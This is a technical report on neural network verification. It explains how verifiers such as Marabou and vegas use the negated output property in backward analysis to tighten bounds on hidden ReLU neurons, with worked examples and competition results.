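# Backward analysis in ReLU network verification: using the output property to tighten bounds on hidden neurons

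## What does a neural network verifier decide, and why do bounds on hidden neurons matter?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs. It proves statements about a trained network's behaviour on every input in some region, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The programs that do this, called verifiers, search for an input that produces a bad output. Because a verifier is looking only for such inputs, it can assume the output is bad and reason back through the layers to narrow the range of values that hidden neurons can take. This technique is called backward analysis.

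### The query and its two answers

The networks in question are feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes an input x through a sequence of layers. Layer k multiplies the values from the layer before it by a matrix of weights Wₖ, adds a vector of biases bₖ, and sends each resulting number through a simple function:

zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  aₖ = max(0, zₖ),  with a₀ = x.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z). Its input z is the neuron's pre-activation value, and its output a is the post-activation value. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so its z is the network's output. The neurons between the input and output layers are called hidden neurons.

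A verification query is the question of whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given unsafe set. In *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a set of tutorial slides on the verifier Marabou, Isac (2026) writes it as a search for an x that satisfies φ(x) and not ψ(N(x)), where N is the network, φ describes the input region, and ψ is the property the output should have. The constraint not-ψ, called the negated output property, describes the outputs that violate ψ. If such an x exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and x is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), which means the property holds everywhere in the region.

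An image classifier for handwritten digits, for example, computes one score per digit and answers with the digit that scores highest. Given an image that it correctly reads as a 7, we may ask whether a slight change to the pixels can alter the answer. The region is then the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small ε, and a violation occurs when another digit's score reaches the score for 7. SAT means that the region contains such an image, and UNSAT means that the classifier is robust around the original. Checking the images one by one is infeasible, because a standard digit image has 784 pixels, and even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). Any of the nine other digits can cause a violation, so a verifier can split the problem into nine queries,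 each with one linear inequality on the output.

A SAT answer is easy to check because it comes with a counterexample, an input that anyone can run through the network. An UNSAT answer comes with no proof by default. In the field's annual contest, a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). If a bound on a hidden neuron excludes a genuine counterexample, the verifier may wrongly report UNSAT.

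### Phases, case splits and the number of cases

All the difficulty comes from the ReLU, which has two linear pieces. A neuron's phase is the piece it is on. In the active phase, z ≥ 0 and a = z. In the inactive phase, z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Each phase is one linear equation and one linear inequality. If we knew the phase of every ReLU, and the region and the violation were also linear, the whole query would be a list of linear constraints.

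Lists of that kind are easy to solve. A linear program (LP) maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. An LP solver, which often uses a version of the simplex method, returns the best value and a point that attains it, or reports that no point satisfies the constraints. For a query with known phases, the absence of such a point proves UNSAT, and any point the solver returns is a counterexample.

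When a neuron's phase is unknown, a verifier can use a case split, which divides the query into one that assumes the neuron is active and one that assumes it is inactive. The original query is UNSAT exactly when both new queries are. Splitting on n neurons gives up to 2ⁿ queries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every query. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, so splitting on every neuron could give 2³⁰⁰ queries, or about 10⁹⁰.

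In practice the search visits a tiny part of that tree. Reluplex extends the simplex method to tolerate violated ReLUs temporarily, repairs them as it goes, and splits only when the repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs. The solver in Ehlers (2017), *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, fixes the phases of some neurons, replaces the rest with a linear approximation and calls an LP solver. If the LP has no solution, no choice of phases for the remaining neurons can give one, so the solver rules out all those choices at once.

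Not every ReLU needs a split. Suppose l and u are lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation value. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active for every input being checked, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive for all of them. If l < 0 < u, the bounds leave both possible, and the ReLU is called unstable. The n in 2ⁿ counts only unstable ReLUs, so each one we can prove always active or always inactive with tighter bounds halves the worst case. Bounds on hidden neurons also matter for the approximation Ehlers used.

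### Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

The fastest way to bound a neuron is interval arithmetic, which takes the range of each incoming value, picks the worst end according to the sign of its weight, and adds up the weighted values. A small example from Singh and colleagues shows the precision this loses. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1]. Two hidden neurons compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both range over [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2]. A neuron in the next layer computes z₃ = a₁ + a₂, for which interval arithmetic gives [0, 4].

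z₃ cannot reach 4, because z₁ and z₂ would both have to equal 2 at the same input. z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1, while z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The true maximum of z₃ is 2. Interval bounds don't account for the two neurons sharing their inputs, and the resulting error grows as it passes through further layers.

To keep track of such connections a verifier needs a linear description of the ReLU that is valid before the phase is known. The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers introduced for this purpose, is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU between its bounds. For l ≤ z ≤ u with l < 0 < u it has three inequalities:

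a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities hold for any ReLU. The third keeps a on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so it depends on l and u. With l = −2 and u = 2, it is a ≤ ½z + 1. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, while the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1.

The area of the triangle is ½·u·|l|, which measures how much falsehood the relaxation lets in. For the bounds [−2, 2] the area is 2. Raise the lower bound to −1 and it drops to 1; raise it to 0 and the triangle collapses onto the line a = z, with no error left. So a tighter bound helps even when it fails to settle the phase. It shrinks the triangle, the smaller triangle gives tighter bounds on the neurons that depend on it, and some of those may become stable. Ehlers exploited the effect by running the process in rounds: compute bounds, build the triangles, solve an LP for the minimum and maximum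 of every neuron, and rebuild the triangles from the result. (He also put the specification among the constraints, an early use of the idea that the next section takes up.)

A verifier that uses only the triangle relaxation is sound but incomplete. Every real behaviour of the network satisfies the relaxed constraints, so if the relaxed query has no solution, the original has none either and the verifier can safely return UNSAT. If the relaxed query does have a solution, that solution may be an artefact of the relaxation, so the verifier cannot conclude anything until it splits neurons or tightens bounds.

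### DeepPoly and CROWN, and a confusing word

Solving two LPs for every hidden neuron is slow. The standard faster substitute has two names, CROWN and DeepPoly, because two groups arrived at nearly the same ReLU bounds. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, shortly before Singh and colleagues presented DeepPoly. Both keep the upper line of the triangle but only one lower line, either a ≥ 0 or a ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area. With one line above and one below, they need no LP solver. To bound a neuron from above, the method writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's post-activation values, then replaces each value by its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain,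 then uses the input ranges to compute the bound.

In the example, z₃ = a₁ + a₂ ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1). Writing z₁ and z₂ in terms of the inputs cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2 on the right-hand side, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than the 4 from interval arithmetic but looser than the true maximum of 2. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the same pair of neurons inside a larger network and gets the same two figures.

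The tighter bound can determine a ReLU's phase. With a bias of −3.5 on z₃, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5, which leaves the ReLU unstable, while substitution gives −0.5, which proves it inactive. With a bias of −2.5, the neuron is still never active, but substitution gives an upper bound of 0.5, which is too loose to prove this.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to certify a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. On small networks, they found that solving an LP for each neuron was orders of magnitude slower.

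The substitution runs from a neuron back towards the input, and its names reflect that direction. Zelazny and colleagues call it back-substitution, Zhang and colleagues write that they "back-propagate" to the input layer, and *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) uses "backward-mode" for the same family of methods. In this report, backward analysis means using the output property to tighten bounds on hidden neurons. The substitution is not backward analysis in this sense, because it uses only the weights, the biases and the input region. In DeepPoly, a constraint on a neuron may involve only neurons that come before it. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, accordingly describe the bounds as computed "in a forward, layer-by-layer fashion", with the substitution as a step inside that forward pass.

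DeepPoly/CROWN bounds are therefore forward-only, meaning they hold for every input in the region, whatever property we are checking. For the digit classifier, all nine queries about one image could share forward-only bounds on the hidden neurons. Output-conditioned bounds also use the negated output property and only need to hold for counterexamples, so each query would have its own.

Bounds that must hold for the whole input region can leave a ReLU unstable even when they are exact. The neuron z₁ takes the value −2 at one corner of the region and 2 at another, so its bounds [−2, 2] are exact. No forward-only method can stabilize this neuron, so the verifier has to split on it or use information beyond the input region.

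### Marabou

This report follows backward analysis most closely in the verifier Marabou. Marabou is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that, given enough time and memory, it returns SAT or UNSAT rather than "unknown". It combines a simplex engine, case splitting and bound tightening. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it grew from a re-implementation of Reluplex into a general tool that handles more than ten types of non-linear constraint.

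Marabou's basic loop, as Isac presents it, starts with a search for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, this branch is UNSAT. Otherwise, Marabou checks the values it found against the ReLUs. If they satisfy every ReLU, they are a counterexample and the answer is SAT. If not, Marabou splits and runs the loop on each part. Version 2.0 adds a procedure that tries to reduce the total amount by which the ReLUs are violated before resorting to a split. This procedure also helps choose which neuron to split on.

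Marabou 2.0 tightens bounds at every new state of this search, by default with DeepPoly/CROWN. It also splits cases by changing bounds. To assume a neuron is inactive, for instance, it lowers an upper bound to zero. Wu and colleagues report that doing this, without adding equations to the simplex engine, cut the engine's running time by more than half. A split and a successful tightening both fix a neuron's phase through its bounds, but only the split leaves a second branch to search.

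Marabou was not among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in the 2025 competition, nor among the thirteen in the newest edition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It came second overall in 2023, ahead of every other verifier that ran without a graphics processor (GPU), and third of eight in 2024, again without a GPU, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. They also describe a fault in the 2024 version. On networks with softmax and bilinear operations, an external optimiser that Marabou relied on could report that no solution existed where the organisers expected counterexamples.

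α,β-CROWN, a tool built on CROWN's bounds, took first place in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now seem to converge on one design, which combines linear bound propagation on GPUs with systematic splitting. Marabou did not take part, so its absence from the table does not show how its speed compares with theirs. Its developers were still teaching it in July 2026.

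## How does the assumption that the property fails constrain a hidden neuron?

A verifier returns UNSAT when it has shown that no input in the region violates the property. A bound on a hidden neuron therefore only has to hold for every counterexample, and it may be false for all the inputs that satisfy the property. Backward analysis uses this by starting from the negated output property and deriving, layer by layer, the ranges in which the hidden neurons would have to lie if a counterexample existed.

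### Values in the region and values on counterexamples

Let X be the input region, N the network and z(x) the pre-activation value of some hidden neuron on input x. Two sets matter:

R = { z(x) : x in X }

C = { z(x) : x in X, and N(x) violates the property }

C is a subset of R and can be far smaller. Forward-only bounds must enclose all of R, while output-conditioned bounds need only enclose C. Forward-only methods cannot show that the neuron z₁ from the previous section is always active or always inactive, because its exact range is [−2, 2]. But if every counterexample would give z₁ a value above 0.5, a verifier can treat it as active for the whole search.

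Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use this as the correctness condition for an extension of Marabou. In their definition, a set of constraints on a layer follows from a query if the constraints hold for every input in the region that produces an unsafe output. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, prove that their bounds meet the same condition. The next section describes their full algorithm.

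If the bounds that every counterexample must satisfy leave any neuron in the network with an empty range, the property holds. Suppose a verifier has derived both z ≥ 3 and z ≤ 2 for one neuron, and both bounds are valid for all counterexamples. Every input gives z some value, but no value satisfies both bounds, so there is no counterexample.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, express the same argument as a minimisation. Write the property as f(x) > 0, so that the counterexamples are the inputs with f(x) ≤ 0. The usual check minimises f over the region. Kotha and colleagues minimise f only over the inputs in the region that also satisfy f(x) ≤ 0. If a counterexample exists, f reaches its minimum at one, so the extra constraint doesn't change the minimum. If none exists, the constrained set is empty and its infimum is +∞ by convention. A positive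 result therefore means that the property holds.

A nonempty range doesn't show whether the property holds. When the property holds, C is empty, but a verifier may still derive a nonempty range for it because the derivation is approximate. Any bound encloses an empty C, even z ≥ 100, so a faulty backward pass does no visible harm on queries whose true answer is UNSAT. A faulty bound causes harm when it excludes a real counterexample.

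These bounds apply only to counterexamples. If a verifier assumes a violation and derives z ≥ 0.5, the neuron may still be inactive on most of the input region, so replacing its ReLU with the identity could change the network's behaviour. Because each query assumes a different violation, the digit classifier needs a separate set of bounds for each wrong digit.

Case splits further narrow the scope of a derived bound. Below a split, the verifier has assumed a phase for some ReLU, and any bound it derives there may depend on that assumption. *PICID* (2025), a paper on learning from the branches a verifier has refuted, therefore applies a derived bound only below the search-tree node where the verifier learned it.

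### A worked example

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the whole argument at a size we can check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and the sum of the two ReLUs is now the network's output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂

a₁ = max(0, z₁),  a₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = a₁ + a₂

The property is y < 2.5, which is true because the largest value y can reach is 2. The verifier has to show that no input satisfies its negation, y ≥ 2.5.

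The forward bounds already worked out for this network put z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2] and a₁ and a₂ in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic then gives y ≤ 4, and the triangle relaxation's upper lines give y ≤ 3. Both limits are above 2.5, so forward bounds alone don't prove the property.

A verifier could now split on ReLU 1. If it is inactive, then y = a₂ ≤ 2 and that branch is UNSAT. If it is active, then y = z₁ + a₂, and the triangle on ReLU 2 still allows y = 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier has to split on ReLU 2 as well. Then y = z₁ ≤ 2 if ReLU 2 is inactive, and y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 if it is active. The proof therefore takes two splits and has three leaves, all UNSAT.

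Backward analysis begins at the other end:

1. Assume y ≥ 2.5, that is, a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5.
2. Since a₂ ≤ 2, it follows that a₁ ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
3. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so z₁ = a₁ ≥ 0.5.
4. The same steps with the neurons exchanged give z₂ = a₂ ≥ 0.5.
5. With both phases known, y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

In terms of the input, step 5 requires x₁ ≥ 1.25, but x₁ is at most 1 in the input region. No value of x₁ satisfies both bounds, so the query is UNSAT, and the verifier shows this without splitting.

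The bounds in steps 3 and 4 are compatible, since the input (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1 and satisfies both. That input isn't a counterexample, because y = 2 there, so satisfying the bounds is necessary for a violation but not sufficient. The contradiction appears only because both phases are now known, which makes the network exactly linear and removes the relaxation error that had let y reach 3. The input (−1, 0) gives z₁ = −1, well outside the derived range. The range is still valid because it only has to hold for inputs that violate the property, and this input satisfies the property with y = 0.

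Backward analysis can also succeed without fixing a phase. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example on the same input square. The outputs are y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 2.5), and the property is y₂ − y₁ > 0. The ReLU behind y₂ is always active, but the one behind y₁ is unstable, with an input in [−2, 2]. DeepPoly can only prove that y₂ − y₁ ≥ −0.5.

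Yang and colleagues then add y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 to the linear constraints and solve LPs for new bounds. The input of the unstable ReLU narrows to [−⅓, 1], x₁ to [−1, 0], and x₂ to [−1, −⅔]. The ReLU is still unstable, but its triangle is much smaller. Running DeepPoly again within these ranges gives y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25. Any counterexample would have to lie in these ranges and satisfy y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, so none exists.

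### Passing a bound back through an affine layer

Step 2 of the worked example uses a general rule: isolate one term and bound the rest. Suppose a layer computes

v = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where each aⱼ has known bounds lⱼ and uⱼ, and suppose every counterexample has v ≥ L. Let Sᵢ be the largest value that the other terms can add up to, so that each term wⱼaⱼ with j ≠ i contributes wⱼuⱼ if its weight is positive and wⱼlⱼ if its weight is negative. Then

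wᵢaᵢ ≥ L − b − Sᵢ.

Dividing by wᵢ gives a lower bound on aᵢ when wᵢ is positive and an upper bound when it is negative. For example, if v = a₁ − 2a₂ + 1 must be at least 0 and a₁ is at most 2, then −2a₂ ≥ −3, so a₂ ≤ 1.5. For an upper limit on v, the same steps apply with the smallest value of the other terms instead of the largest.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) proves that, for a single linear constraint, this rule gives the tightest separate ranges that contain every point satisfying the constraint. The ranges can't be tighter because the rule sets every other variable to the extreme that leaves the isolated variable the most room. The paper applies the rule to the network's inputs, but the same arithmetic works at any layer, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of terms.

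The rule weakens as layers get wider. Let M be the upper bound on v from interval arithmetic. For a positive weight, the rule is the same as

aᵢ ≥ uᵢ − (M − L)/wᵢ.

In the worked example M = 4 and L = 2.5, so the gap M − L is 1.5 and a₁ ≥ 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The gap measures how far the forward intervals overshoot the violation. It was smaller than the range of either incoming term in the example, but with several hundred terms it can easily exceed the range of every one, and then the rule doesn't tighten the bounds on any neuron in the layer.

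The rule also handles only one constraint at a time. Zhou and colleagues use x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 to show how constraints interact. If both variables lie in [0, 2], neither constraint alone lowers the upper bound on x₁ below 2. Adding them gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so x₁ ≤ 1. An LP considers all the constraints together and finds such combinations, but needs more computation than the rule.

A verifier built on the simplex method does part of this automatically, because it stores an affine layer as equations that can be solved for the layer's inputs as well as its outputs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in Marabou. Marabou takes an equation with one variable on the left, substitutes the best current bounds of the other variables into the right-hand side, and keeps the result if it is tighter than the variable's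 existing bound. As the simplex method rearranges its equations, a hidden neuron can end up on the left and an output on the right. The same procedure then uses the output's bounds to bound the hidden neuron.

### Passing a bound back through a ReLU

For a = max(0, z), what we can conclude about the input z depends on the kind of bound we have on the output a:

- If a ≥ l for some l > 0, then z ≥ l. Only the active piece produces positive outputs, and on that piece z = a. The phase is fixed.
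- If a ≤ u, then z ≤ u, because z never exceeds max(0, z).
- If a = 0, then z ≤ 0. The neuron is inactive, but there is no new lower bound on z, since −0.1 and −100 both produce an output of 0.

A lower bound of zero or less on a ReLU's output adds no information, because the output is never negative. For the same reason, a negative upper bound cannot be satisfied, which proves UNSAT.

Isac and colleagues illustrate the upper-bound rule with a neuron whose input and output both have the upper bound 7. If the solver later finds that the output is at most 5, the input is at most 5 as well. They make Marabou produce checkable proofs for UNSAT answers, in which the ReLU rules need special treatment. A checker can confirm a bound from an affine layer by adding up multiples of the network's equations. When no such sum can justify a bound, the proof includes a lemma that gives evidence for a bound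 on one side of the ReLU and names the rule used to derive the bound on the other side. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) has a similar list for ReLUs.

The rules do surprisingly well on a toy query from the same paper by Isac and colleagues. The network is a chain with b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = max(0, b₁), b₂ = −2f₁ and y = max(0, b₂). The question is whether some input with x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1] gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5. Isac and colleagues give an example proof that splits on both ReLUs and has three leaves, and they note that other proofs exist.

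Backward reasoning gives a shorter proof. If y ≥ 0.25, then b₂ ≥ 0.25. Since b₂ = −2f₁, it follows that f₁ ≤ −0.125, which is impossible because a ReLU's output is never negative. This proof needs no split. It also doesn't use the input region, so no input, inside the region or outside it, can produce y ≥ 0.25.

### Why the triangle relaxation does not replace the ReLU rule

The worked example shows that the separate ReLU rule adds information even when an LP already contains the triangle relaxation, whose inequalities connect a to z. The later-layers LP for z₁ contains only the neuron's own layer, the layers after it and the negated output property. In the example, its constraints are the bounds −2 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 2, the two triangles, y = a₁ + a₂ and y ≥ 2.5. We want the smallest z₁ that they allow.

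As before, a₂ ≤ 2 forces a₁ ≥ 0.5. The triangle's upper line is a₁ ≤ ½z₁ + 1, so ½z₁ + 1 ≥ 0.5, which gives z₁ ≥ −1. The LP attains this bound at z₁ = −1, a₁ = 0.5, z₂ = a₂ = 2. The bound is tighter than −2 but leaves ReLU 1 unstable. The ReLU rule gave z₁ ≥ 0.5 from the same bound on a₁.

The difference comes from convexity. The points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both lie on the graph of the ReLU. An LP's feasible set is convex, so if it contains both points, it also contains the line segment between them, which passes through (−1, 0.5). The ReLU's output at −1 is 0, so this point is not on the graph. The rule excludes it by using the actual function, but no set of linear constraints that is valid for the whole graph can exclude it.

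In this example, adding the earlier layers tightens the bound further but still leaves ReLU 1 unstable. A whole-network LP, which contains the input region, every layer and the negated output property, gives z₁ ≥ −0.5.

Rebuilding the triangle with the new lower bound of −1 does help, and the later-layers LP then gives z₁ ≥ −0.25. Rebuilding once more gives z₁ ≥ 0.3125, which proves that the ReLU is active. So on this query the triangle alone needs three rounds of LPs to fix a phase that the ReLU rule fixes in one step. A verifier should therefore bound the post-activation value a₁ first and then apply the exact ReLU rule to the result. If it uses the LP only to bound z₁, it may miss a phase that it could have fixed this way.

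### Leaky ReLU

The ReLU rules lose information because the ReLU maps every negative input to zero. The Leaky ReLU, max(αz, z) with a small positive slope α, does not. It is strictly increasing, so each output comes from exactly one input: z = a when a ≥ 0, and z = a/α when a < 0. Any bound on the output, positive or negative, therefore becomes a bound on the input. With α = 0.1 the two functions compare as follows:

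| Bound on the output | ReLU input | Leaky ReLU input |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0.5 | z ≥ 0.5 | z ≥ 0.5 |
| a ≤ 0.5 | z ≤ 0.5 | z ≤ 0.5 |
| a ≤ 0 | z ≤ 0 | z ≤ 0 |
| a ≥ −0.3 | no new bound | z ≥ −3 |
| a ≤ −0.275 | impossible | z ≤ −2.75 |

Dividing by the slope also magnifies any looseness. On the shallow piece, an output range of width 0.025 becomes an input range of width 0.25 if the slope is 0.1, and 2.5 if the slope is 0.01. The ReLU is the limiting case, where the slope is zero and the lower bound disappears.

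Wu and colleagues work with Leaky ReLUs because they verify Decima, a neural network that uses them to schedule jobs on computer clusters. Their worked example is a small network with two hidden layers and α = 0.1, and the property is that one output always exceeds the other. The forward pass can't prove this. When they assume the property is violated, solving an LP gives an upper bound of −0.275 on the output of one neuron in the last hidden layer. The forward pass had already given a lower bound of −0.3. The output must therefore be negative, so the neuron is on its shallow piece and its input lies between −3 and −2.75.

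The backward pass then reaches the first hidden layer, where a violation would require one neuron's post-activation value to lie between −7.5 and −1.5. The forward pass bounds that value between −0.1 and 1 on the input region. The two ranges don't overlap, which proves the property without a case split.

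## How does the forward-backward algorithm work, step by step?

Wu and colleagues designed their algorithm for networks on which forward-only bounds are especially loose. Decima, the scheduler they verify, is a graph neural network (GNN). It computes a list of numbers for each node of an input graph, called the node's embedding, from the embeddings of neighbouring nodes. Written as an ordinary sequence of layers, Decima has 140 layers in their benchmarks, and the error of a forward pass can grow exponentially with depth. Their tool, vegas, therefore alternates a forward pass from the input region with a backward pass from the negated output property, and each pass uses the bounds that the other produced.

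### Two enclosures for every layer

The algorithm uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a complicated set of values with a simpler enclosing shape, called an abstract element. The simplest is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. A DeepPoly element adds the two lines per neuron described earlier.

The algorithm stores a forward element Fₖ and a backward element Bₖ for each layer k, where layer 1 is the input and layer L is the output. Affine steps and activations count as separate layers, so a neuron's pre-activation and post-activation values each get their own bounds.

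Both elements must contain every value that a counterexample produces at that layer, but they may exclude values that only other inputs produce. Every element starts as ⊤ ("top"), which excludes nothing.

Any kind of abstract element will do if it comes with these operations:

- A transformer T takes an element for one layer and returns an element for the next. If the first contains a layer's values, the second contains the values that the next layer computes from them.
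- A meet, written ⊓, combines two elements for the same layer into one that keeps every point they share.
- A conditional transformer, written cond(F, C), narrows an element F using linear constraints C. It may leave in points that violate C, but it never removes a point of F that satisfies C.
- The empty element ⊥ ("bottom") contains no points.

Boxes, DeepPoly and general polyhedra all qualify, and vegas uses DeepPoly. One run of the algorithm goes as follows:

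1. Compute F₁, …, F_L from the input region towards the output.
2. Condition F_L on the negated output property. If the result is empty, return HOLD, which means that the property holds and the query is UNSAT.
3. For each layer from L down to 2, compute new bounds on every neuron and use them to narrow Bₖ. If Bₖ becomes empty, return HOLD.
4. Go back to step 1 unless the stopping rule applies.
5. If no element has become empty, give the remaining problem to an exact solver.

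Steps 1 to 4 can prove the property but can never refute it. Only the exact solver in step 5 can return a counterexample.

### The forward pass

The pass begins by enclosing the input region in F₁. For each later layer it computes

Fₖ = T(Fₖ₋₁) ⊓ T(Bₖ₋₁).

In the first round every backward element is still ⊤, so the second term adds nothing and the result is an ordinary DeepPoly analysis. From the second round on, Bₖ₋₁ holds bounds that depend on the negated output property. If a ReLU is active under these bounds, for example, the transformer can use a = z instead of the triangle's upper line. The forward pass still runs from input to output, but the bounds it produces now depend on that property too.

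Ordinary CROWN-style analysis uses the output property much later than the forward-backward algorithm does. Luna, a tool for computing such bounds, uses the coefficients of the output specification only in the final substitution from the output node, according to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026).

The algorithm applies T to the forward element as well as the backward element, which is usually smaller, because a smaller input to DeepPoly does not always give a smaller output. For a ReLU with z in [−2, 1.9], DeepPoly's area rule selects the lower line a ≥ 0. If the range narrows to [−1.5, 1.9], the rule selects a ≥ z, which allows a = −1 at z = −1, a point excluded by the relaxation for the wider range. Combining both results protects against this loss of precision. Wu and colleagues prove that the combined transformer is sound and at least as precise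 as T alone. It calls T twice and the meet once, so for most common types of element its running time grows at the same rate as T's.

### The test at the output

The forward pass ends with a set F_L that contains every possible output. The algorithm intersects F_L with the set of outputs that violate the property. If the intersection is empty, no input in the region can cause a violation, and the algorithm stops.

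If something remains, it becomes the first backward element:

B_L = cond(F_L, negated output property) ⊓ B_L,

where the B_L on the right is the one from the previous round. Suppose the forward pass puts two outputs y₁ and y₂ in [0, 4] and [3, 6], and a violation means y₁ ≥ y₂. Then every counterexample has y₁ ≥ 3 and y₂ ≤ 4, so the two ranges shrink to [3, 4] before the backward pass reaches any hidden layer.

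### The backward pass and its linear programs

At each layer k below the output, the algorithm solves two LPs for every neuron, one for the smallest value that the neuron can take and one for the largest. These are later-layers LPs. Each contains

- the affine equations that connect layer k to the layers after it, all the way to the output;
- a linear relaxation of every activation in those layers;
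- the current lower and upper limits of the neurons in layer k and in all later layers;
- the negated output property.

To handle Decima's Leaky ReLUs, vegas extends Ehlers's triangle. For slope α and input bounds l < 0 < u, the relaxation is

a ≥ αz,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ αl + (u − αl)(z − l)/(u − l).

The last line joins (l, αl) to (u, u). When α = 0, it is the ReLU line from before. An activation with a known phase needs no relaxation.

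Let cᵢ and dᵢ be the minimum and maximum that the LPs return for neuron i. The algorithm then updates the backward element:

Bₖ ← cond(Fₖ, cᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every i) ⊓ Bₖ,

where vᵢ is the value of neuron i in layer k. The LPs produce only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Conditioning Fₖ on those limits keeps whatever else the forward pass recorded about the layer, such as DeepPoly's lines, and the meet keeps what earlier backward passes found.

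The direction of the pass matters because the LPs for layer k use the limits of all later layers, which the same pass has already narrowed. The pass also reaches each neuron's post-activation value before its pre-activation value. If the new limits on the pre-activation value lie on one side of zero, the neuron's phase is known and its activation becomes linear. Wu and colleagues point out that DeepPoly can represent this linear relation exactly, which makes the next forward pass much more precise.

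### The input layer stays as it was

The backward pass stops at layer 2, and B₁ remains ⊤ throughout. This preserves soundness, as Wu and colleagues remark, because ⊤ excludes nothing. But the method of Yang and colleagues from the previous section narrows the input ranges, which is also sound as long as the new ranges keep every counterexample.

The LPs in the backward pass leave out the input layer, so they cannot account for two neurons in the first hidden layer sharing an input. The LP for layer 2 contains layer 2 and everything after it, but not the equations that compute layer 2 from the input, and no other LP in the backward pass contains those equations either.

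A network with one input x in [−1, 1] shows the effect. Let

z₁ = x,  z₂ = x + 2,  y = 2·max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) + 2.

The second ReLU is always active, so y = 2·max(0, x) − x = |x|. The property y > −0.5 therefore holds, but DeepPoly can prove only y ≥ −1, because it uses a single linear lower bound for the first ReLU and both bounds it can choose from give −1.

Now assume y ≤ −0.5. The forward ranges for the two post-activation values are [0, 1] and [1, 3]. The LPs lower the first value's upper bound to 0.25 and raise the second's lower bound to 2.5. One layer further back, they give z₁ ≤ 0.25 and z₂ ≥ 2.5. These bounds require both x ≤ 0.25 and x ≥ 0.5, so no counterexample exists. However, if the elements treat each neuron's range separately, the algorithm will not detect this contradiction. Both ranges are nonempty, the first ReLU is still unstable, and a second round returns the same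 bounds.

An LP over the whole network proves this property, because its constraints a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ ≥ x together give y = 2a₁ − x ≥ |x| ≥ 0. Extending the backward pass to layer 1 would amount to the same thing, because a later-layers LP for the input would include every layer of the network.

### Why an empty element proves the property

The proof follows a single hypothetical counterexample x* through the algorithm and shows that no step can remove it.

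At the start every element is ⊤, so each contains the values that x* produces. In the forward pass, F₁ encloses the input region and therefore contains x*. If Fₖ₋₁ and Bₖ₋₁ both contain the values of x* at layer k − 1, then T(Fₖ₋₁) and T(Bₖ₋₁) both contain its values at layer k, and so does their meet. At the output, x* violates the property by definition, so conditioning on the violation cannot remove its output.

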